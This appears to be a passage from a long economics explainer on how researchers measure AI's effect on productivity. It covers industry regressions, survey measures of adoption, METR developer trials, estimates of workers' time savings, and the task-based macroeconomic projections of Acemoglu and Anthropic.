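Training hours should fall if a firm is running down its skills, but they could also fall because AI teaches people faster. Testing people without AI can distinguish the two. These tests matter most for tasks that people must sometimes do without AI. The hospitals in Poland and Norway could measure the effect on unaided work because their doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI.

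Economists can check whether firms are still developing future senior staff by tracking the ratio of beginners to experienced workers, the share of senior jobs filled by promotion and how long senior vacancies stay open. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already tracks employment by experience and AI exposure. If experienced workers become scarce, their pay should rise faster in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found little sign of that in base salaries, though their data leave out bonuses and shares.

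The most direct test is to compare output several quarters after the cut between firms that cut training or maintenance and similar firms that didn't. How long to wait depends on what the firm stopped doing. The Cursor projects lost their extra speed within two months, while Terry followed patents for four years. In the example, measured productivity is still above its original level three years after the cut, so ending a study then would make the neglect look like a success.

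## Comparing industries and countries by their use of AI

Few economists have the records needed to follow individual firms for years. Industry growth figures are public, so many economists look for AI's effect by comparing industries instead. If AI is raising productivity, growth should have sped up most in the industries where people use AI most. For example, it should have sped up more in software publishing than in restaurants. Economists who recently made this comparison have found anything from a clear link to no link.

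### The regression and its conditions

The standard method is a regression, which plots one point per industry and fits a straight line:

change in productivity growth = *a* + *b* × AI use + other influences

The slope *b* is the extra acceleration that goes with one more percentage point of AI use. With a slope of 0.05, an industry where 30 percent of firms use AI would have sped up by 1 percentage point more than one where 10 percent do.

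The slope measures AI's effect only if the other influences are unrelated to AI use. Otherwise it includes part of their effect:

estimated slope = true effect + (covariance of AI use and other influences ÷ variance of AI use)

Suppose AI has no effect, but remote work has helped industries that employ many graduates. If a 10-point higher share of graduates raises growth by 0.2 points, and industries with 10 points more AI use have a 20-point higher share of graduates, the estimated slope of growth on AI use will be 0.04. This bias could affect real estimates. Bass and Leukhina (2025) found in *Industry-Level Growth, AI Use and the U.S. Postpandemic Recovery* that productivity had recently grown faster both in industries with more AI use and in industries with more college-educated workers.

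High productivity growth may also lead to AI use, because an industry with fast-growing sales has money to spend on new tools. This would make the estimated slope too steep, while random errors in measuring AI use make it too shallow. If half the variation in measured use is error, the estimated slope will be about half the true one. The slope will also be too small if AI use in one industry raises productivity in another, as when an accounting firm uses AI to give restaurants better advice.

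Even a correct slope leaves out any gain that AI brought equally to every industry, because that gain is included in the intercept, *a*. Multiplying the slope by average AI use gives a rough national estimate, but this assumes that an industry that doesn't use AI gained nothing from it.

### Counting the users

Most of the American comparisons get their data on AI use from the Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17 percent.

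It has risen steadily since, reaching 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the new wording, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so this change has had little visible effect.

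Other ways of measuring AI use give very different figures. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares the Census figure with one survey of workers and another of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census answers by employment. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports how many workers use generative AI and how much of their time they spend using it. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index based on what customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, pay for.

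| What the figure counts | Date | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18 |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32 |
| Workers using generative AI for their job | Jan–Feb 2026 | 43 |
| Labour force at firms that use AI, according to executives | Nov 2025 | 78 |
| Businesses paying for AI, in the Ramp index | Sept 2026 | over 50 |
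| Work hours spent using generative AI | Early 2026 | 5.2 |

Much of the spread comes from firm size. Businesses with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, according to Allen. In the spring of 2026, 37 percent of them used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), compared with about 20 percent of all firms. The share of firms using AI therefore mostly reflects small businesses, while an industry's productivity depends heavily on large ones.

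The wording of the question also changes how industries compare. Based on the increases Allen reports, the broader question raised measured use from about 5 to 12 percent in manufacturing and from about 23 to 33 percent in professional services. The ratio of measured use in professional services to that in manufacturing fell from nearly five to less than three. A line fitted to the industries' AI use and productivity would change with the wording, even though their productivity did not.

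The yes-or-no measures don't show how much a business uses AI. A plumber who once asked a chatbot to draft a letter counts the same as a software company whose AI agents write most of its code. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The St. Louis Fed notes that the Ramp index omits free tools and AI features inside other software. Worker surveys can capture free tools, but only if workers realise they are using AI.

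### Exposure scores and conversation logs

Some economists estimate AI exposure instead of using surveys. They judge which of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, and average the results into a score. They then average the scores over all the jobs in an industry. If 60 percent of an industry's staff work in an occupation that scores 0.5 and the rest work in one that scores 0.1, the industry scores 0.34.

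A score based on the jobs that existed before ChatGPT has an advantage over a survey because later productivity growth can't have affected the score. But it measures what AI could do, and firms may not have adopted AI. A hospital may employ many clerks whose work AI could do but not allow AI to access patient records. The scores also go out of date as AI improves.

Logs of AI conversations show actual use. One of the six measures that Luck tested for CSIS came from about two million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Such logs cover one AI company's users, and researchers can identify the task from them more easily than the employer. A request to fix code looks much the same whether it comes from a bank, a software company or a student. To turn logs into an industry measure, researchers generally have to assume that people in the same occupation use AI equally in every industry.

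### The results

The table lists five comparisons of US industries. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller of the Kansas City Fed ran two, and Syverson and Luck each ran one. Bick, Blandin and colleagues ran the fifth in *Mind the Gap* (2026), using their own survey of workers instead of the Census survey.

| Comparison | What it relates to AI use | Latest data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed, first version | Growth in output per hour since late 2023 | Mid-2025 | Positive, R² 0.19 |
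| Kansas City Fed, second version | Change in contribution to national growth since the 2010s | Mid-2025 | Almost none, R² 0.03 |
| Syverson | Change in contribution, 2019–25 against 2007–19 | 2025 | Positive, but could be chance |
| Luck | Acceleration in productivity | 2024 | None, on any of six measures |
| Bick and colleagues | Growth above the industry's pre-2020 trend | Third quarter of 2025 | Positive and statistically significant |

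R² is the share of the differences between industries that the fitted line accounts for. In the first row, AI use accounts for 19 percent of the differences in growth, and in the second row it accounts for 3 percent of the differences in contributions.

### Industries that were already growing fast

The first Kansas City Fed comparison relates AI use to how fast industries grew, not to whether their growth sped up. On its fitted line, an industry with 10 points more AI use grew 2 percentage points a year faster. But Tedeschi found, in the analysis that Axios reported, that industries that use AI heavily were already growing faster before the pandemic.

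The information sector includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. Its output per worker rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Part of this 11.5-point gap is usual, because the sector has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010 and the economy 1.2 percent. Growth was about 6 points above average in the sector and about 1 point above average in the economy, a difference of 5 points. That is still large, though it rests on a single year.

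Bick and colleagues subtract each industry's pre-2020 growth rate to account for earlier trends, and they still find a link between AI use and productivity growth. Industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 percentage points higher gained an extra 2.9 points of cumulative growth between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025. Measured from 2019, the figure is 3.7 points, so only about 0.8 points of the advantage arose before generative AI was widely available.

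That timing also helps test whether pandemic overhiring explains the gains. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune, thinks technology companies' earlier job cuts were probably a correction for it. But cutting surplus staff only restores the productivity lost by overhiring, so the two effects should roughly cancel over the whole period from 2019. Instead, AI-heavy industries gained in both the earlier and later parts of that period. Overhiring may have enlarged the later gain, but something else must have contributed.

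### Large industries and small ones

An industry's contribution to national growth is its own growth multiplied by its share of the economy. An industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows 10 percent contributes 0.2 points, while one that makes up 20 percent and grows 2 percent contributes 0.4. Contributions show where the national pickup came from, but they are a poor test of whether AI raises productivity, because they differ largely with industry size.

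The slopes in the two Kansas City Fed comparisons are on different scales: the first is 0.20 for industries' growth, and the second is 0.0043 for their contributions to overall growth. If the average industry makes up 5 percent of the economy, a slope of 0.20 for growth should become about 0.01 for contributions (0.20 × 0.05). The actual slope is a little under half of that. The link is weaker than the first comparison suggests, partly because the second removes growth that these industries already had in the 2010s, but it isn't as close to zero as the R² of 0.03 suggests.

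The estimated effect on national growth also depends on how industries are weighted. The Kansas City Fed weights them by value added, and Syverson by hours worked. The information sector employs 1.8 percent of workers, so weighting by employment, its 6 percentage points of extra growth add about 0.1 points to national growth. Weighting by value added, they add about 0.3 points if the sector produces about 5 percent of GDP.

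Both comparisons find that some of the largest gains came from industries that use little AI. Retail is the main exception to Syverson's pattern. Only about 14 percent of retailers used AI in May 2026, compared with 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Yet retail productivity accelerated sharply. Without retail, Syverson's correlation is more than twice as strong, and chance becomes a much less likely explanation. He admits that dropping retail puts him on "thin statistical ice", and there is no good reason to drop it. If retail could accelerate without much AI, other industries could have done so too.

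Çakır Melek and Miller also found that the gains were concentrated. They added up industries' contributions to growth, starting with the lowest. The total stayed below zero until it covered 64 percent of the economy, so the strongest 36 percent produced all of the net growth. Manufacturing used AI less than the information sector did, but its contribution rose more.

### What about twenty industries can show

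Most of the disagreement would be unsurprising even if all these economists were measuring the same true effect, because there are so few industries. Suppose AI caused the entire 0.7-point acceleration and average AI use is 20 percent. The true slope is then 0.7 ÷ 20, or 0.035. Suppose also, to take plausible round numbers, that other influences make industries' accelerations differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, and that AI use differs by a standard deviation of 10 points. With 20 industries:

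standard error of the slope = 2 ÷ (10 × √20) = 0.045

The slope is smaller than its standard error, so the test would usually find no significant effect even though AI explained everything. With 60 industries, close to the number in the BEA's detailed accounts, the test would still miss the effect more than half the time. It would need about 130 industries for the slope to reach two standard errors.

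Luck argues that his result rules out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024. It probably does rule out very large effects. The same method detected a link between hoarded labour and slower growth in hours, so the data aren't pure noise. But it could easily have missed a moderate effect, especially as his data stop in 2024, when well under a tenth of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services.

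The same calculation is a reason to distrust the positive results. With 20 industries, a slope must be about 0.09 or more to be significant, and multiplying that by average AI use of 20 percent gives 1.8 points a year, more than twice the whole acceleration. The estimates are too large to take literally. About 7 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in early 2025, so the first Kansas City Fed slope implies that AI was adding 1.4 points a year. If 41 percent of workers use AI, Bick and colleagues' slope implies about 12 points of extra growth in under three years, but national growth exceeded its 2010s rate by only about 2 points over that time. Either the slopes include other advantages of AI-heavy industries, or AI's effect is concentrated among the heaviest users and a straight line exaggerates it for everyone else.

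Results from so few industries can also depend on how an economist classifies one of them. Highfill and Samuels used a version of the regression that follows industries over time:

growth = industry average + year average + *β* × (1 if the sector uses AI heavily and the year is 2022 or later) + other influences

They counted the quarter of sectors that used AI most in 2022 as heavy users and found that total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 2 points a year faster there than earlier patterns would predict, and labour productivity about 1 point faster. When they ranked sectors by AI use in 2018 instead, neither result was significant, although the only change to the list was that finance replaced education. The data end in 2023, when only 4 or 5 percent of firms reported using AI, so generative AI is very unlikely to be the main cause of the effect, if it is real.

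### Making AI and using it

Several of the industries that use AI most also produce it. Within the information sector, Çakır Melek and Miller trace the recent gains to publishing, which includes software, and to data processing and hosting. In professional services, computer systems design was one of the main sources. AI developers' sales now make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. Fast growth in these industries may therefore reflect booming sales of AI rather than higher productivity among its buyers. Highfill and Samuels did not try to separate makers from users because companies are often both.

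Economists had the same dispute about computers. Around 2000, Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued that part of the late-1990s acceleration in productivity was cyclical and that most of the rest came from the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. On this view, industries that bought computers, such as banking, had gained little from them.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve reached a different conclusion in 2000 using growth accounting. They added the contribution of capital deepening from computers, software and communications equipment to that of efficiency gains in making computers and chips. The total was about two-thirds of the roughly one-percentage-point acceleration in productivity growth. But growth accounting weights computers by their cost, so it can't be used to determine whether the bank's purchases were worthwhile.

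Kevin Stiroh, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tested that in 2002 by comparing industries. He measured how heavily they relied on information technology in 1995, before most of the acceleration, which made reverse causation less likely. Productivity growth increased more in the heavy users than in other industries, even when he excluded the computer makers. Nearly all of the national acceleration came from industries that either made the technology or used it intensively. Highfill and Samuels summarise his work as finding that investment in the technology went with faster growth in labour productivity but not in TFP.

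Later data weakened Gordon's cyclical argument. Productivity growth stayed strong through the 2001 recession and until about 2007, with large gains in services that used computers. His doubts about how long computers would lift growth look more accurate, since productivity growth then slowed. Oliner and Sichel's account of the late 1990s became the consensus, but little in it suggested that productivity would keep growing quickly after technology investment slumped in 2001.

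Stiroh's link has held up less well. In 2014 Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues found little evidence that manufacturing industries using more information technology had faster productivity growth after the late 1990s. Their results for the 1990s depended on how they measured the use of that technology. An industry comparison can therefore be right about one period but not the next. Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years between Solow's 1987 remark and a consensus on how computers affected productivity. Reaching that consensus required better statistics as well as more years of data.

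### The United States and Europe

Countries can also be compared, because Americans use AI more than Europeans do. In early 2026, 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32 percent in the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. The European figures ranged from 26 percent in Italy to 36 percent in Britain. The gap was wider in time spent, with Americans using AI for 5.2 percent of their working hours, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy, according to the St. Louis Fed.

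Surveys of firms seem to show the opposite. About 20 percent of European firms used AI in 2025, compared with 17 percent of American firms under the Census Bureau's broader question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of the discrepancy to differences in the questions. European statisticians list eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition, which reminds firms of uses they might otherwise forget. If American firms had the same ratio of general use to use in production as European firms, about 34 percent would have been using AI in early 2025.

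If AI were driving the acceleration in American productivity, Europe should have had a smaller acceleration. But in the early figures, output per hour in the euro area barely grew in 2023 and 2024. This is only weak evidence against AI as the cause, because European firms also faced a surge in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States uses AI most and has grown fastest, but this is weak evidence for AI because American productivity was already growing faster. Between 1995 and 2025, output per hour rose 85 percent in the United States and 29 percent in Europe, or about 2.1 and 0.9 percent a year. Only a gap wider than the usual 1.2 points a year could count as a sign of AI.

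The St. Louis Fed applies the slope across American industries to the 11-point difference in AI use and calculates that the United States might have had an extra 3.2 points of cumulative growth since 2022, which would roughly double the normal gap over that time. But the same slope implies 12 points of extra growth nationally, so the real figure is probably much smaller.

Data-centre investment further complicates the comparison, as incprodmonitor's *Productivity Bite* points out. The United States could pull ahead of Europe by building AI, even if workers in both places gained equally from using it.

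Management may matter more. Bick and colleagues find that differences in employers' encouragement to use AI statistically account for 80 percent of the gap in use between the United States and Europe. Firms that reward and promote good performance are more likely to encourage their staff to use it. The paper also cites earlier research that credited management with most of America's lead in computer investment and in the returns to it. If well-run firms both adopt AI sooner and improve faster without it, a country with more of them will lead in both AI use and productivity growth even if AI contributes nothing.

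Bick and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing industries within 29 European countries. Their regression includes a separate average growth rate for each country and each industry. In effect, they check whether finance outgrew construction by more in Denmark than in Poland when the gap in AI use between the two industries was also larger in Denmark. A national recession or a Europe-wide boom in finance can't produce that pattern. Industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 points more cumulative growth in the periods ending in 2024. The same regression for 2015–19, before AI use took off, showed a small and insignificant link.

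That check makes it unlikely that AI-heavy industries were simply continuing an old trend, which is Tedeschi's objection to the American results. It doesn't rule out new shocks that hit particular industries in particular countries. High gas prices, for example, hurt German chemical plants far more than German software companies, and chemical plants probably use less AI. The estimate is also suspiciously large. If about 20 percent of European firms use AI, the estimate implies that AI had added 4 to 10 points to European productivity by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with how little Europe's output per hour had grown.

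## Experiments on tasks and estimates of time saved

Comparisons of industries and countries can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that differs between them, but an experiment can, because the researcher controls when AI is used. Suppose a firm tosses a coin for each job, and its staff use AI only when the coin lands heads. The two groups of jobs should be equally hard on average, and the same people do both, so any difference in time that is too large for chance is probably due to AI.

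An experiment's result applies only to the people, jobs and version of the tool that were tested. Using it to estimate the effect on national output per hour takes several more steps, and economists disagree about most of them.

### Customer support

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), used data on 5,172 agents who handled customer-support chats for a large company that sells business software. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

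The company introduced the assistant gradually, so at any time some agents had it and others didn't. The study compared how agents' work changed when they got access with how it changed among agents who were still waiting. This is weaker evidence than assigning access at random would give, because the estimate would be too high if managers gave the tool first to teams that were about to improve anyway.

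Access to the assistant raised the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15 percent on average, or 13 percent less time per issue (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 percent. The most skilled and experienced agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

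Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool spreads the habits of the best agents, since the messages of less skilled agents came to resemble those of skilled ones. Some of this was learning, because agents who had used the tool still resolved more issues per hour during software outages than before they had it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also suggests that not everyone benefits, because AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

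A call centre's average gain therefore depends on how experienced its staff are. If novices gain 30 percent and veterans gain nothing, a centre with equal numbers of each gains about 15 percent, while one where a tenth of the staff are novices gains about 3 percent. In an early version of the study from 2023, which people still quote, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported slightly different figures of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices.

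### Programmers who felt faster

Early experiments on programming found even larger gains. In one, programmers built a simple web server 56 percent faster with AI. But AI models' training data includes many such servers, and little professional programming resembles that task.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a more realistic test in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. After they had described each job and forecast how long it would take, a random draw decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

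The table converts the results into minutes, for a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' own forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The raw averages differed by 34 percent, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19 percent estimate adjusts for this.

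The developers could predict fairly well which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and their estimates of its effect hardly changed after they finished the jobs.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI code. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown. Someone who has worked on a program for five years has less to gain from help, and knows things about it that nobody has written down for the AI to read. The result fits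 the customer-support study, where the best agents also gained least. Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small projects or unfamiliar code.

### The second trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), but both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's time.

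METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours and that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

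The choice of tasks submitted to a trial can greatly change the estimate of time saved. In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to nine hours each and the other five to two hours each, saving 45 percent of the total time. If the developer submits only the first five, the measured saving will be 10 percent.

Timing the work had also become harder. Developers who ran an agent often did something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours to count for the job.

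The estimate has moved by 37 percentage points since the first trial, from 19 percent slower with AI to 18 percent faster. If the intervals reported for both estimates are 95 percent intervals, the change is about 2.4 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. The missing jobs and developers probably made AI look less useful, so they can't easily explain the improvement, and better tools are the likelier reason. The first trial was careful, but within a year its estimate no longer described AI's effect on the same kind of programmer.

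### Speed and value

The first trial's other finding, that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, has held up better. This is a problem for every estimate that relies on people's own reports of time saved.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

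A researcher can truthfully report that AI made them much faster even if it added nothing to the value of their work. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours, spending 30 on analysis and 10 using AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 130 hours without AI, so the researcher is more than three times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the chart and done 40 hours of analysis. If the chart is worth only as much as 10 hours of analysis, the week's work is no more valuable than it would have been without AI.

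Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

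### A paper that MIT disowned

One widely cited result is no longer part of the evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which leading economists praised. The paper described a company that had introduced an AI tool at random among more than 1,000 materials scientists, and reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents.

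In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Reviews of AI's effects written before then may still include the paper's figures. Outsiders could not check those figures because the company was anonymous and the data were private.

### Asking workers how much time they save

Experiments cover at most a few thousand people. To estimate the time saved across the whole workforce, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey about 5,000 American adults every quarter. Those who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it.

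In November 2024, users of generative AI reported saving an average of 5.4 percent of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). That was 1.4 percent of all workers' hours, counting those who didn't use AI as saving nothing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the saving across all workers at 2.0 percent a year later and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure.

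The researchers convert saved time into productivity with a standard model of production. In a rough version, if labour makes up 0.625 of costs and becomes 1.4 percent more effective while capital stays the same, output rises by 0.625 × 1.4, or about 0.9 percent. The published estimate for late 2024 was 1.1 percent. It uses wage data, which probably raises the result because well-paid workers such as programmers save the most time. *AI's Productivity Is Finally Hitting the Real Economy* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports a later estimate from the same team that saving 1.6 percent of hours implies up to 1.3 percent more productivity.

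At the same ratio, the latest saving of 2.2 percent implies a gain of about 1.7 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, the gain is about 0.5 percentage points a year, equal to most of the 0.7-point acceleration in labour productivity. It should also raise total factor productivity (TFP), because people are doing more with the same equipment. Yet utilization-adjusted TFP has grown only about 0.2 points a year faster since 2023 than before. Either workers overstate the savings, much of the saved time produces no extra output, or something else has slowed TFP growth.

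There is some reason to doubt the time savings that workers report. Workers used AI in 6.3 percent of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Dividing the 2.2 percent of hours saved by 6.3 percent gives 0.35, which implies that workers get about 35 percent more done in an hour with AI. The figure for late 2024 was almost the same, at 33 percent, although AI improved enormously in between. People may be giving a rule of thumb instead of an estimate. The survey could also be missing the largest gains, because its top answer is "more than 4" hours, whether the true saving is 5 hours or 25.

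### From saved hours to output

Suppose ten people at an advertising agency work a total of 400 hours a week, and AI saves 40 of those hours on drafting. The table shows one way they might use the saved time.

| Use of the saved time | Hours | Effect on output that clients pay for |
|---|---|---|
| A slower pace and longer breaks | 10 | None |
| Checking and correcting AI drafts | 10 | None |
| Waiting for a client's lawyers to approve the drafts | 10 | None |
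| Extra versions that no client pays for | 4 | None |
| More work for paying clients | 6 | Up 1.5 percent |

The saving of 10 percent has shrunk to a gain of 1.5 percent. The staff could truthfully report in a survey that drafting now takes 40 fewer hours, particularly if their colleagues make the corrections.

Staff benefit when they take saved time as leisure, but this raises measured productivity only if recorded hours fall. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that Bick expects this leisure to shrink, since "sooner or later" employers will notice and ask for more. The agency could also employ fewer people, or hire someone to speed up approvals. The losses in the table therefore depend partly on time and management, though some savings also weaken skills or make code harder to maintain.

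Surveys of workers can also miss gains. If a company automates a task completely and dismisses the people who did it, nobody is left to report the saving. A question about hours also misses better work done in the same time. Researchers can test whether reported savings led to changes in pay or hours by linking workers' use of AI to employment records, as Danish researchers have done.

### Hulten's theorem

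To project what savings on individual tasks could do for a whole economy, economists often use a rule based on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × average cost saving

The reasoning starts with the total cost of everything the economy does. If it performs task 1 *q*₁ times at a cost of *c*₁ each, and so on for the other tasks, the total is:

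*C* = *c*₁*q*₁ + *c*₂*q*₂ + …

If AI cuts the cost of task 1 by a fraction *g* and everyone goes on doing the same things, total cost falls by *g* × *c*₁*q*₁. Dividing by *C* gives the percentage fall, which is *g* times task 1's share of total cost. Output hasn't changed, so this is also the TFP gain. If AI makes several tasks cheaper, the total gain is the sum of the gains from each.

Firms will also adjust, for instance by using more of the task that has become cheaper. Economists can ignore this under the theorem when the saving is small, because if firms were already using the cheapest mix of tasks, changing it slightly saves almost nothing more. The theorem also relies on prices reflecting costs, which is less true where companies have little competition.

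For example, if customer support made up 1 percent of the economy's costs and AI cut those costs by 13 percent, the result would be a one-time rise of 0.13 percent in total factor productivity (TFP).

### Acemoglu's inputs and Anthropic's

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used this rule in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took from earlier research that about 20 percent of work is exposed to AI and that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23 percent of that work. That leaves 4.6 percent of all work (0.20 × 0.23). For the saving in labour costs he used 27 percent, an average from the customer-support study and an experiment on professional writing. Labour is a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4 percent:

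0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

TFP would be 0.66 percent higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. But some of his inputs now look low. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, not on models that write text and code, and AI can do far more today than in 2024.

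In *AI and Growth* (2024), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put a wider range of published inputs into the same framework. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, and the median, 0.68, was ten times Acemoglu's figure.

In November 2025 Anthropic published an even higher estimate. It had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and judge how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The typical saving was about 80 percent. Anthropic weighted the savings by each task's share of its occupation's time and each occupation's share of total wages, and assumed no gain on tasks missing from the sample. It estimated that if the whole economy adopted such models over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster and TFP about 1.1 points faster.

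Working backwards from Anthropic's figure of 18 percent over ten years shows where it differs from Acemoglu's. Anthropic measures gains in logarithms. A time saving of 80 percent makes a worker five times as fast, which is a gain of 1.61 (the natural logarithm of 5). With gains of that size, AI would have to affect about 11 percent of the wage bill to produce the 18 percent total (0.18 ÷ 1.61).

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic, approximately |
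|---|---|---|
| Share of work affected | 4.6% | 11% |
| Labour gain on that work | 27% | 161% |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 11% |

Anthropic's result is about 16 times Acemoglu's. The share of work affected accounts for a factor of 2.4, and the gain on each task for a factor of 6. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much time AI saves when people use it, which experiments measure. Anthropic lists trials that found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and one that found a loss. With a saving of 26 percent on the same 11 percent of work, labour productivity would grow only about 0.3 points a year faster.

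Both estimates are projections that combine savings on tasks with assumptions about adoption. Neither uses data on what the economy has produced since 2022, so they can't show whether AI raised productivity in 2025. Anthropic also says its figure is not a prediction, because it leaves out how quickly firms adopt AI and assumes that models stop improving.

### Why Anthropic lowered its estimate

The 1.8-point estimate assumes that every conversation succeeds. In January 2026 Anthropic multiplied the gain on each task by the share of attempts that succeed, again as judged by Claude. About two-thirds succeed in the Claude app, so the estimate fell to 1.2 points (1.8 × 0.67). It fell to 1.0 points for businesses that connect Claude to their own software, where the success rate is lower.

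This correction is probably too small, because it assumes a failed attempt takes no time. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand and 12 with AI, but AI fails a third of the time and the worker then has to redo the job by hand. The average time is 12 + 60 ÷ 3 = 32 minutes. On Anthropic's logarithmic scale, that is about 39 percent of the original gain, which would reduce 1.8 points to about 0.7. Workers who can tell in advance where AI will fail would lose less time.

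Anthropic also tested the effect of bottlenecks within a job. Economists describe the strength of these bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The table shows the results of Anthropic's formula for an invented job in which AI makes a fifth of the work five times as fast. It also shows Anthropic's estimates for the economy before allowing for failures.

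| Elasticity | Gain in the invented job | Labour productivity growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 1 | 38% | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 49% | 2.2 to 2.6 |

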